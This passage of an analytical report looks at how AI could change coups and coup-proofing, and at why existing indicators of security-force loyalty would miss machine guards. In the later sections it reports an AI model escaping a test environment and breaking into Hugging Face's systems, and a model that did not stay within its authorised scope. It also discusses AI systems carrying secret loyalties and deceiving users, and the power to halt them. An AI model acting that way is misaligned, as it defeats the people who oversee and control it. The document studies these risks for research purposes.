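Informers have interests of their own, and some will invent a plot or join one. Software can search for warning signs without informers in the officer corps. Gunitsky's main example is China's Zero Trust system, which compared records from over 150 state databases and flagged 8,700 officials for suspected embezzlement or nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

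Zero Trust monitored civil officials, so the claim that a similar system could catch disloyal officers is an extrapolation. Embezzlement usually leaves financial records, while officers can plan a coup in person and leave their phones at home. If bureaucrats could get Zero Trust withdrawn, commanders with armed brigades could press much harder against a similar one, which fits Sudduth's argument that an army can deter a ruler from taking precautions.

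Errors are another difficulty. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that a regime has to choose how readily its software labels someone a risk. A low threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, and a high one misses real threats. Suppose that 10 of an army's 10,000 officers are plotting. A high threshold that flags half the plotters and 0.1 per cent of the other officers identifies 5 plotters and about 10 innocent officers. A low threshold that flags 90 per cent of the plotters and 2 per cent of the others identifies 9 plotters and about 200 innocent officers. If the ruler dismisses or demotes everyone on the second list, he gives about 200 loyal officers and their friends a reason to want him removed.

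### Holding key sites and resisting a coup

There is much less evidence that AI systems are already used for these two tasks. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) judged that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them. They added that human operators were still responsible for keeping those systems within the law. Their judgement concerns armed forces in general and does not rest on an inspection of any ruler's palace guard. Governments have good reason to hide such use, so the lack of public examples does not prove that there is none.

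The closest documented case is in broadcasting. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, walked onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. In October 2024 Margarita Simonyan, who runs the state network RT, told an interviewer that a growing number of its anchors were not real, as Gunitsky and Schneier recount in *The AI Autocrat* (2026). Simonyan was pleased that such anchors need no salary and cannot be arrested.

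She is a propagandist describing her own network, but nothing in her account is technically surprising. An AI-generated anchor replaces one person who could refuse to read the ruler's announcement during a coup. But it does not guard the building, and plotters who seize the transmitter can broadcast whatever they like.

Machines that could hold a gate or fight a rebel battalion without human soldiers are still hypothetical. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Running 500 robots around the clock would cost about $79 million a year at $18 an hour, and about $4.4 million at $1. Most governments could afford the lower figure, but it covers only operating costs, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks.

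If AI guards did work, they could influence a coup before firing a shot. Fewer undecided commanders would expect the plotters to win if they believed the palace's guards would never negotiate or defect.

### Suppressing crowds

Regimes already use AI widely to find protesters. In 2023 Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that the authorities had used security cameras and facial recognition to help arrest hundreds of people. The Signal's *The other AI* (2023) describes how the authorities first used the technology to identify people who had joined demonstrations, then, after the invasion of Ukraine, began to intercept protesters before they could demonstrate.

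Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes more recent punishments for much smaller acts. In June 2026 a 15-year-old girl from Stavropol Krai received 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing the surname of Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader, on a bus stop. Officers from the police unit for combating extremism were monitoring the district around the bus stop, so people did at least part of the surveillance in her case. In Astrakhan, the authorities identified a pensioner from surveillance footage, and he received three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings.

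Court records are good evidence that a regime uses a technology, but they leave out everyone the technology failed to identify. Other evidence comes from journalists and leaks, which Sania, Ziosi and Barez relied on for a study of six state AI systems. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* summarises the study. These sources therefore over-represent countries where courts publish their cases or insiders talk to reporters.

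Worldwide figures exist, but they cover digital repression in general, with or without AI. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, report that the average country's digital repression score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They attribute much of the rise to AI, which only a few repressive states used heavily in 2021 and which poorer governments can now afford. But the score also reflects censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, and a government can shut down the internet without AI. The rise is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI has spread.

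Surveillance may also reduce the number of protests that guards have to face. A study in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024), suggests that fewer people protest after public safety agencies acquire this kind of technology. An MIT economist told the Bulletin that autocracies may come to look less violent because they will stop unrest before it begins. This would matter for the loyalty of the security forces, because soldiers would have fewer occasions to refuse orders to shoot at protesters.

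The technology does not always favour the ruler. Feldstein and Joshi mention Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters organised through smartphones and social media and forced their leaders from office. In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, the political scientist Molly Roberts expects AI to follow the pattern of social media, which people used both to organise and to repress. In all the Russian cases, people still made the arrests. Robot palace guards and fully autonomous machines that could clear a square of protesters are projections.

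### The argument that a check on power would disappear

Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize a state and keep it. The argument has five steps:

1. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society.
2. These people can refuse. Throughout history their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has limited what leaders could do.
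3. AI systems that surpass the best human experts, and that can control drones and robots, could do these people's work.
4. Leaders could have such systems built to obey one person or a small group.
5. A leader would not need to replace the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

If all five hold, a head of state or a senior officer could carry out a coup without persuading anyone to join. Davidson and colleagues use "coup" more broadly than Powell and Thyne, who exclude a sitting ruler's seizure of extra powers. Davidson and colleagues also expect that the new ruler would not need people's cooperation afterwards, because he could replace his supporters too and strikes would no longer hurt him.

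The first two steps have strong support, including the fall of Omar al-Bashir in Sudan. But refusal is an unreliable check, because guards who have committed crimes for the regime, like Iraq's secret police, have little to gain by refusing.

The third step is the most uncertain. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it requires AI far more capable than 2025 systems, though they note that many researchers and industry leaders consider such AI plausible within five or ten years. Governments are already planning to replace office workers with AI. According to Gunitsky, Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These statements show what rulers want, but office work is very different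 from defending a palace.

On the fourth step, Davidson and colleagues concede that AI will not be loyal to leaders by default and that many people will press for systems that follow the law. They give three reasons why loyalty might win anyway:

- Leaders have the authority to demand it.
- Developers may find it hard to specify when a system should refuse an order, because laws, instructions and ethics can conflict.
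- A war or other emergency could rush systems into service.

In one of the report's scenarios, a government trains military robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, and the robots then carry out some illegal orders. This step is more plausible in an autocracy than in the democracies the report mainly aims to protect, because an autocracy would have fewer courts, journalists and officials to object.

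The fifth step relies on evidence from past coups, which may not apply to machine guards. Officers who stayed in barracks during those coups might do so again if they faced machines, but they might also fight harder against a ruler who planned to replace them all.

### Secret loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues add two risks that could hurt a ruler as easily as help him. The first is that an AI system could appear to serve an institution while secretly serving someone else. They think the head of a leading AI company is most likely to arrange this.

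A person who replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems could order those systems to build loyalty to him into the next generation, which would pass it on in turn. An army could test its robots carefully before buying them and still miss a loyalty that AI systems had planted years earlier. Researchers have already trained AI systems to deceive users about their intentions. Davidson and colleagues describe this deception as basic and easy to discover, but they expect more advanced systems to hide it better.

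The second risk is that very few people will have access to the strongest AI. Davidson and colleagues cite a forecast that by early 2027 the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars, which few organisations can pay. Access could also narrow within those organisations, because if AI systems take over AI research, executives will no longer need to share the most powerful models with a large staff. The executives could then use these models to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military systems, while their opponents had much weaker tools.

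Exclusive access also makes secret loyalties harder to detect, because an outside inspector may have to rely on a weaker AI than the one he is inspecting. A ruler who buys AI guards from the only company able to check them has to rely on the company's assurance that they are loyal to him.

### Enforcers who shirk or defect

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats still depend on other people even with better surveillance. Surveillance does not enforce anything by itself, so a regime still relies on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. He expects the burden on autocrats to grow in unexpected ways.

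Surveillance could also increase the police's workload. Suppose cameras raise the number of dissidents that a city's police can identify from 100 to 1,000 a month. Officers would have to make ten times as many arrests, some of them of neighbours or teenagers, and each would give an officer another chance to let someone go. The ruler can use the surveillance to monitor the police, as Gunitsky describes, and punish those who shirk. But if a whole unit refuses, he needs another unit to punish it.

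The evidence from Russia fits Lian's view, since software there helps find people but officers arrest them. Davidson and colleagues, however, describe machines that replace the enforcers, so his objection does not refute them. The two sides disagree mostly about whether and when such machines will exist. Both could be right, because a few hundred reliable machines might protect a palace from a coup long before anyone could build enough to control every city. A ruler with such a guard would have less to fear from his generals but could still lose the support of his police in an uprising.

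### The controller may not be the ruler

When AI systems replace soldiers, control lies with whoever can in practice command, halt or alter those systems, who may not be the ruler who paid for them.

Gunitsky and Schneier expect much of this power to pass to engineers, whom they call digital praetorians after the Roman guard that auctioned off the empire. A ruler cannot judge technical work, so the people who maintain his systems could change what he sees without his noticing. Gunitsky imagines a repeat of Yevgeny Prigozhin's 2023 march on Moscow in which engineers have made a deal with the challenger. The engineers could delay alerts by a few hours or make a recognition system fail at the right moment. If the plotters need only a few hours to capture the ruler, the engineers could decide the outcome without joining the fighting.

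Gunitsky gives no example of engineers doing this, but he does show that Russia treats them as hard to replace. When IT specialists began to leave in 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, exempted their employers from taxes, and later spared IT workers from mobilisation. These concessions are evidence that IT workers had bargaining power, but not that they were disloyal.

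Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it, which gives power to foreign suppliers and their governments. Anthropic, an American AI company, released its Fable model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Schneier writes, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it could not tell foreigners from Americans. According to Gunitsky, the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A palace guard that depended on Fable would have been useless for more than two weeks. The United Arab Emirates would face this risk because two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, are to operate the large data centre central to its AI plans.

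Rulers may still prefer a foreign supplier to a local one, as many have preferred foreign soldiers, who have no relatives in rival factions. Bahrain has recruited most of its police from Pakistan, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to suppress revolts. But the Byzantine emperors' Varangian Guard depended on the emperor for protection, Gunitsky notes, whereas an American company answers to a powerful state of its own.

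Anyone can download and modify China's open models. A ruler who runs one on his own computers does not have to worry that the supplier will cut him off, but he depends more heavily on his own engineers.

Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could also seize some military systems and disable others, Davidson and colleagues warn. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The target was not a military network, but the incident makes AI-assisted intrusion harder to dismiss as science fiction.

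A software fault could disarm a ruler without any enemy action, because machines that run the same software can all fail together. Soldiers fail for different reasons and at different times. If a palace has five units, each with a one in ten chance of failing in a crisis, and the failures are independent, all five will fail together about once in 100,000 crises. That rises to once in ten crises if a single software flaw causes all the failures.

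An AI system that is loyal to the right person is also no use if it does more than he asked. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company shelved the model in September 2026 after tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

Halting a system that misbehaves can also take time. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline during training, reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Armed machines could do a lot of harm in that time, so a ruler would want a command that stops all of them at once. But anyone who gained access to that command could disarm him just before a coup.

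## Would today's indicators register loyal AI forces?

No ruler in the datasets on security forces relied on armed machines, so researchers cannot yet check the indicators against real cases. This section instead applies the published coding rules, with some arithmetic, to three hypothetical cases. The conclusions are not findings from any study.

### A guard of machines

A hypothetical country has an army of 80,000 and a presidential guard of 20,000, which answers to the president and is based in the capital. Its effective number of ground forces, which weights each force by its share of the soldiers, is 1.47. The president dismisses the guards and hires 1,000 operators to run armed autonomous systems, machines that can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The operators take orders only from him.

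The army now has 98.8 per cent of the ground personnel, and the effective number falls to about 1.02. A researcher with only this series would conclude that the president had almost stopped counterbalancing. But if the machines work, officers who attempt a coup will face a guard that may be as dangerous as the old one and will not hesitate to fire. Böhmelt and Pilster found the fewest coup attempts at about two equal forces, so a forecast based on their curve would wrongly predict more attempts.

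Belkin and Schofer's index would fall too. The country would still have two armed organisations, but the paramilitary share of its armed forces would drop from 20 per cent to 1.2 per cent. If the standard deviation of that share across countries were 20 percentage points, the index would fall by about 0.9 points.

Counting each machine as a soldier does not solve the problem, because the result would depend on how the manufacturer had designed the machines. The effective number returns to 1.47 if 20,000 small machines replace the guards, but it is 1.12 with 5,000 larger machines that together fight equally well.

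The count of counterweights works better because De Bruin bases it on command and location. The operators are outside the army's command, so the count stays at one if they work in the capital. But they might sit in a base 300 miles away while the machines stand at the palace gates, and a coder who recorded only the operators' base would drop the counterweight. Coders would need to record the machines' location separately from that of the control room, which plotters could attack instead.

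### One supplier for two forces

Suppose instead that the army of 80,000 and the guard of 20,000 keep all their soldiers, but both buy their communications, drones and targeting software from the same company. The effective number is still 1.47 and the country still has one counterweight, because neither force has changed its size, commander or base. But the company's engineers could now shut down both forces' systems, and so could anyone who stole the engineers' access or had legal power over the company.

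An engineer allied with the plotters could shut down the guard's systems and leave the army's running. The guards would keep their rifles but lose their drones and any way to talk to each other.

The plotters would also need to recruit fewer people. If each person they approached had a one-in-twenty chance of betraying them, approaching two system administrators would expose the plot about 10 per cent of the time, while approaching thirty officers would expose it almost 80 per cent of the time.

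Researchers could reveal this dependence by applying the effective-number formula to suppliers, using the share of soldiers who rely on each one. The result is 1.47, the same as for organisations, if the army and the guard have different suppliers, but 1 if they share one. A lower number for suppliers than for organisations shows that the forces are less independent than they look.

### Machines inside the army

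Another president has an army of 100,000 and no presidential guard. He adds autonomous units to the army's garrison in the capital, with 500 staff on the army's payroll. The organisation chart puts the units under the general staff, but their software accepts orders only from the president's office. If a general sends a brigade to the palace, it will face units that army headquarters cannot command.

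The effective number is 1 and the count of counterweights is zero, both before and after the change. These units fit De Bruin's definition of a counterweight, because they are outside the general staff's control in practice and close to the seat of power. The indicators miss them because decrees, press reports and memoirs describe who formally commands a unit, and few of the people who write them would know whose orders its software accepts. A president can change whose orders a machine follows by changing a setting, which leaves fewer visible signs than when Iraq's Republican Guard changed its role but kept its name. The Guard added brigades and recruited outside Tikrit.

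The opposite mistake is also possible. If a guard reports to the president on paper but the defence ministry manages the accounts that authorise its machines, a coder would record the guard as a counterweight even though the generals could switch its machines off.

### Ethnic codes, purges and spending

Suppose the president who bought the machine guard belongs to a group that makes up 12 per cent of the population. Before the change, his group supplied all 20,000 guards and 10 per cent of the army, which gave it 28 per cent of the posts in the two forces. If it also supplies all 1,000 operators, its share falls to 11 per cent. A measure comparing this share with the group's share of the population would show a heavily stacked force becoming a balanced one, although every person who can direct the guard still belongs to the president's group. Harkness's code for paramilitary units drawn from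 the leader's own group would be more reliable here, because it does not depend on the size of the unit.

Automation also frees rulers from a limit on ethnic stacking that Asad faced in Syria, where his group was small. A ruler who needs 1,000 operators instead of 20,000 guards can fill every post from one clan. If he buys the machines from a foreign company, the engineers who maintain them will not belong to any ethnic group listed for the country, so an ethnic code cannot classify them.

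Purge records would show a short burst of activity if the president removed the old guard's senior officers, with Jin's purge sign present that year and absent the next. The president may then have less reason to purge army officers, because they cannot get past the AI forces. He can also quietly withdraw an officer's authorisation to use the army's systems while leaving him his rank, salary and office. The officer loses his power to attempt a coup, but newspapers have no dismissal to report.

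Jin's sign for spending cuts, which compares each year with the previous three, would be just as misleading. Suppose the country spends $1 billion a year on its forces, then $1.3 billion in the year it buys the machines, and $850 million a year after that because it no longer pays the guards. The sign would appear only in the three years after the purchase, although the machines protect the president equally well from the year they are bought.

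Powell's measure, spending per soldier, would jump from $10,000 to about $16,000 in the year of the purchase and then fall to about $10,500. He found fewer coup attempts where this figure was higher, but the soldiers in this example got no pay rise.

### Which way the combined score moves

Jin's score would rise for a few years after the president bought the machine guard and then return to its old level. This is because the signs of purges and spending cuts would appear and then disappear, while a presidential guard would exist throughout. The score would not change if the army and guard adopted the same supplier. It also would not change if a president hid machines inside the army, unless they let him disband an existing guard, which would lower it.

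Adding a seventeenth indicator for the presence of an autonomous guard would raise the score even when an outsider could switch the guard off, because the model forces every indicator to have a positive weight. To capture this vulnerability, a researcher would have to word the indicator so that its presence meant safety, such as "no outsider can halt the guard".

A contract for AI guards can make a president safer from his officers but more vulnerable to the system's engineers. Jin's model puts these opposite changes on a single scale, so its score would probably barely move.

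In all three cases, none of the indicators captures the president's exposure to whoever controls the machines, because none records who controls them. The table shows how the indicators would register his protection. It leaves out the shared supplier because that arrangement adds exposure but no protection.

| Indicator | Machines replace the guard | Machines inside the army |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number | Wrong direction | Misses the protection |
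| Belkin and Schofer's index | Wrong direction | Misses the protection |
| Count of counterweights | Registers the guard but not its strength | Misses the protection unless a source reveals who commands the machines |
| Ethnic share of the forces | Wrong direction | Misses the protection |
| Purges | Brief rise, then misses the protection | Misses the protection |
| Spending cuts | Temporary rise for unrelated reasons | Misses the protection |
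| Jin's combined score | Temporary rise, then no change | Misses the protection, or wrong direction if an old guard is disbanded |

### Why past results may not carry over

Even a perfect count of machine guards would not measure how much protection they give. In De Bruin's explanation, counterweights defeat coups because their members distrust the plotters' promises and resist. A machine has no pay or position to lose, so whether it resists depends on its instructions, and therefore on whether its controller stays loyal.

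Suppose human guards defend the ruler in 60 per cent of coup attempts, while machines defend him in 95 per cent if their controller is loyal and in none if the controller has joined the plotters. The ruler is then safer with machines only if the controller stays loyal in more than about 63 per cent of attempts. Researchers can use past coups to help estimate how often human guards defend rulers, but those coups provide no evidence about how often the controllers of machines would stay loyal.

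A forecast from past data would also assume that the missing soldiers mean less resistance to a coup. If Powell's coefficient of -0.311 for the number of ground forces refers to the effective number, the fall from 1.47 to 1.02 would raise a coup's chance of success from 50 per cent to about 56 per cent. The true change could be much larger in either direction.

Other results depend on army officers' motives and should carry over as long as the army is human. De Bruin found more coup attempts in the year after a ruler created a new force. Officers who saw the president installing machines at the palace would have at least as strong a reason to act before the work was finished, particularly if they expected him to replace them next. Matthews's finding that presidential guards make it harder to capture the ruler may also hold, because locked doors and armed machines can delay plotters regardless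 of anyone's motives.

Cause and effect will be hard to separate in the first real cases, because there will be few of them and the rulers who most fear a coup may be the first to buy AI guards.

### People still supply and repair the machines

A defender of the existing indicators could reply that machines still need people to own the factory, deliver the ammunition, charge the batteries and replace worn parts. These people work in organisations with commanders, budgets and ethnic ties, which researchers already know how to record. A coder could record the same details for a repair depot as De Bruin does for an armed force. Cabinet posts might become more informative, because a civilian defence minister who signs the contract for the machines also chooses who will maintain them.

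The strength of this reply depends on how quickly a refusal takes effect. If 2 per cent of the working machines break down each day and every mechanic goes on strike, 87 per cent are still running after a week, which is how long Powell and Thyne require plotters to hold power for a coup to count as successful. About 30 per cent are still running after sixty days. Mechanics could therefore help to decide a long uprising or a civil war, but most coups would be over before their strike had much effect.

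Someone who can cut the machines' power supply or cancel their authorisation can stop them within minutes or hours. Only a few people may have this access, so even a careful record of a depot's 2,000 mechanics would leave out those who matter most on the day of a coup. The reply also weakens if robots take over manual work such as repairs, which the Forethought report predicts will happen with sufficiently advanced AI.

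### An index of AI and democratic backsliding

A country index that already covers AI might seem to fill the gap. In 2026 a small team published a pilot index of how vulnerable 27 countries are to democratic backsliding (the gradual erosion of democratic institutions) made worse by AI. Higher scores mean less vulnerability, and they run from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark. The index combines 29 indicators specific to AI with 88 on the general health of democracy, grouped into five drivers:

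- economic inequality caused by automation
- a polluted information environment
- fragmentation of the elite as wealth becomes concentrated
- regulators who cannot keep up with AI and technology companies
- political polarisation

None of the five drivers covers security forces. The third, which the team calls "elite defection", concerns competition over wealth and power, not officers who change sides. The fourth leaves out the use of AI inside the executive branch, a gap the team acknowledges and hopes to address in later versions. The team also lists surveillance and loyalty screening as threats that future work should model. So none of the three presidents would directly change his country's score by buying the machines, though the general indicators might fall later if he used them against his opponents.

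The team's averaging method also matters for anyone who wants to add armed AI to such an index. The team takes the simple average of the five drivers, so a country's strengths can offset a weakness. When the team instead used a geometric mean, which penalises low values more heavily, New Zealand fell from 10th to 19th because of its polarisation score.

The choice of averaging method would matter even more for armed forces. Suppose a country scores 80 on four drivers and 5 on a new one for control over armed AI. Its simple average is 65 and its geometric mean is 46. Both would be too high if one person could use the armed AI to take the capital.

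Another difficulty is that the team does not penalise countries for missing indicators. This is reasonable if the gaps come from weak statistics offices, but it rewards secrecy. A government with scores of 80 on two indicators and 20 on two others averages 50. If it hides the two low scores, it averages 80. Governments have the most reason to hide the facts needed to measure loyal AI forces.

Reporting AI measures separately from an overall score avoids some of these problems. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) has a separate indicator for government uses of AI that seriously threaten human rights, the rule of law or democracy. Experts in each country assess public documents and government activity for the index. Its compilers concede that a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well overall. Researchers who study coups should likewise be able to see a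 country's record on armed machines separately from its overall score.

### What researchers could record instead

A more useful dataset would have one row for each armed AI system in each country and year, and would link each system to the force that uses it. Five variables would capture most of what the existing indicators miss.

| Variable | Proposed coding rule | What open sources can reveal |
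|---|---|---|
| Command | List every office that can order the system to move or fire without anyone else's approval | Formal command often, actual access rarely |
| Halt | Code 1 if anyone outside the ruler's own staff can stop the system without his consent, and name them | Little, except after an incident |
| Update | Code 1 if anyone outside the ruler's own staff can change the software without his consent, and name them | Sometimes, from contracts and manuals |
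| Suppliers | Count the independent suppliers, and record whether the system needs all of them to work | Names often, dependence less often |
| Human refusal | Code 0 if no person has to approve the use of force, 1 if one person does, 2 if two or more do | Official policy often, practice rarely |

Each variable also needs a code for "unknown". Carey and Mitchell record government support for militias as absent when no source mentions it. If coders did the same with a power to halt a machine, the most secretive governments would look the safest.

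These variables would distinguish the three cases. When machines replace the guard, the human refusal score falls from 2 to 0. When the army and guard share a supplier, the same company appears for both forces under the halting and updating variables. When the president hides machines inside the army, the command variable lists his office, while the formal chain of command lists the general staff. A mismatch like this would be worth recording separately.

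The number of suppliers is the easiest indicator to misread, because the same count can describe arrangements with very different risks. The Forethought report recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Suppose each of two companies has an independent 2 per cent chance of withdrawing its service in a crisis. If one equips the army and the other equips the guard, the chance of losing both forces' systems is 0.04 per cent. But if every machine needs both companies, one for its software and one for its network, the chance of losing both forces' systems is almost 4 per cent, about twice the risk of relying on a single supplier.

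Coders also have to decide what counts as independent. An AI model is a trained program, and a system is a product built around it. Two companies can sell different systems that run on the same model and so share its flaws or secret loyalties. Official documents may not help coders identify the model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a study of AI rules in places such as the European Union, South Korea and Kenya, examined 52 official definitions of general-purpose or generative AI. Half described a model and only four described a system in the EU's sense. The EU was the only jurisdiction to separate the two in binding law.

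Suppliers are still the best place to start, because companies announce contracts, governments publish some purchases, and coders can identify equipment from photographs of parades or wreckage. Command is harder to measure, because coders can find decrees and organisation charts but not the list of accounts authorised to control a machine.

Coders can easily find official policy on human refusal and give it too much weight. A government may truthfully state that a person approves every strike, but an operator who receives 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each. Coders should record the policy and the practice separately, and look for documented cases where an operator refused and the refusal held.

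Who can halt or update a system is the most important thing to know and the hardest to discover. The study of twenty jurisdictions found 136 provisions on evaluating and verifying AI, but only four called for testing whether a system can be stopped, overridden or prevented from resisting shutdown. Three were in a New South Wales framework and one in India's guidelines. Ninety of the 136 allowed self-assessment, which usually gives outsiders less to examine. These are mostly civilian rules, and armed forces are likely to publish even less.

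Incidents sometimes reveal a power to halt AI models that documents do not. When Anthropic shut off its Fable model in June 2026 after an order from the US government, it became clear that the government could in effect halt the model worldwide. Coders could then record this power for the days before the order too. But if coders learn about such powers only from incidents, countries and suppliers that have had an incident will look more exposed than those whose arrangements have not been tested.

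Expert judgement could fill some of the gaps. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes how more than 4,200 scholars and other experts help measure over 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories. Specialists on a country's army could probably judge whether a unit answers to the president or the generals, and whether its operators would dare to refuse an order. Very few could know who holds the administrator accounts, and those who did would usually be bound to secrecy. If several experts relied on the same rumour, their agreement would add little evidence.

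The dataset should also include long-standing democracies, which Jin left out because he considered coup-proofing unnecessary there. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared the AI systems of different regimes and found that the features that enable authoritarian practices, such as the integration of administrative and military infrastructure, do not correspond neatly to regime type. If a democracy bought armed machines for its capital and coders began tracking it only once it became an autocracy, the dataset would have no earlier rows for comparison.
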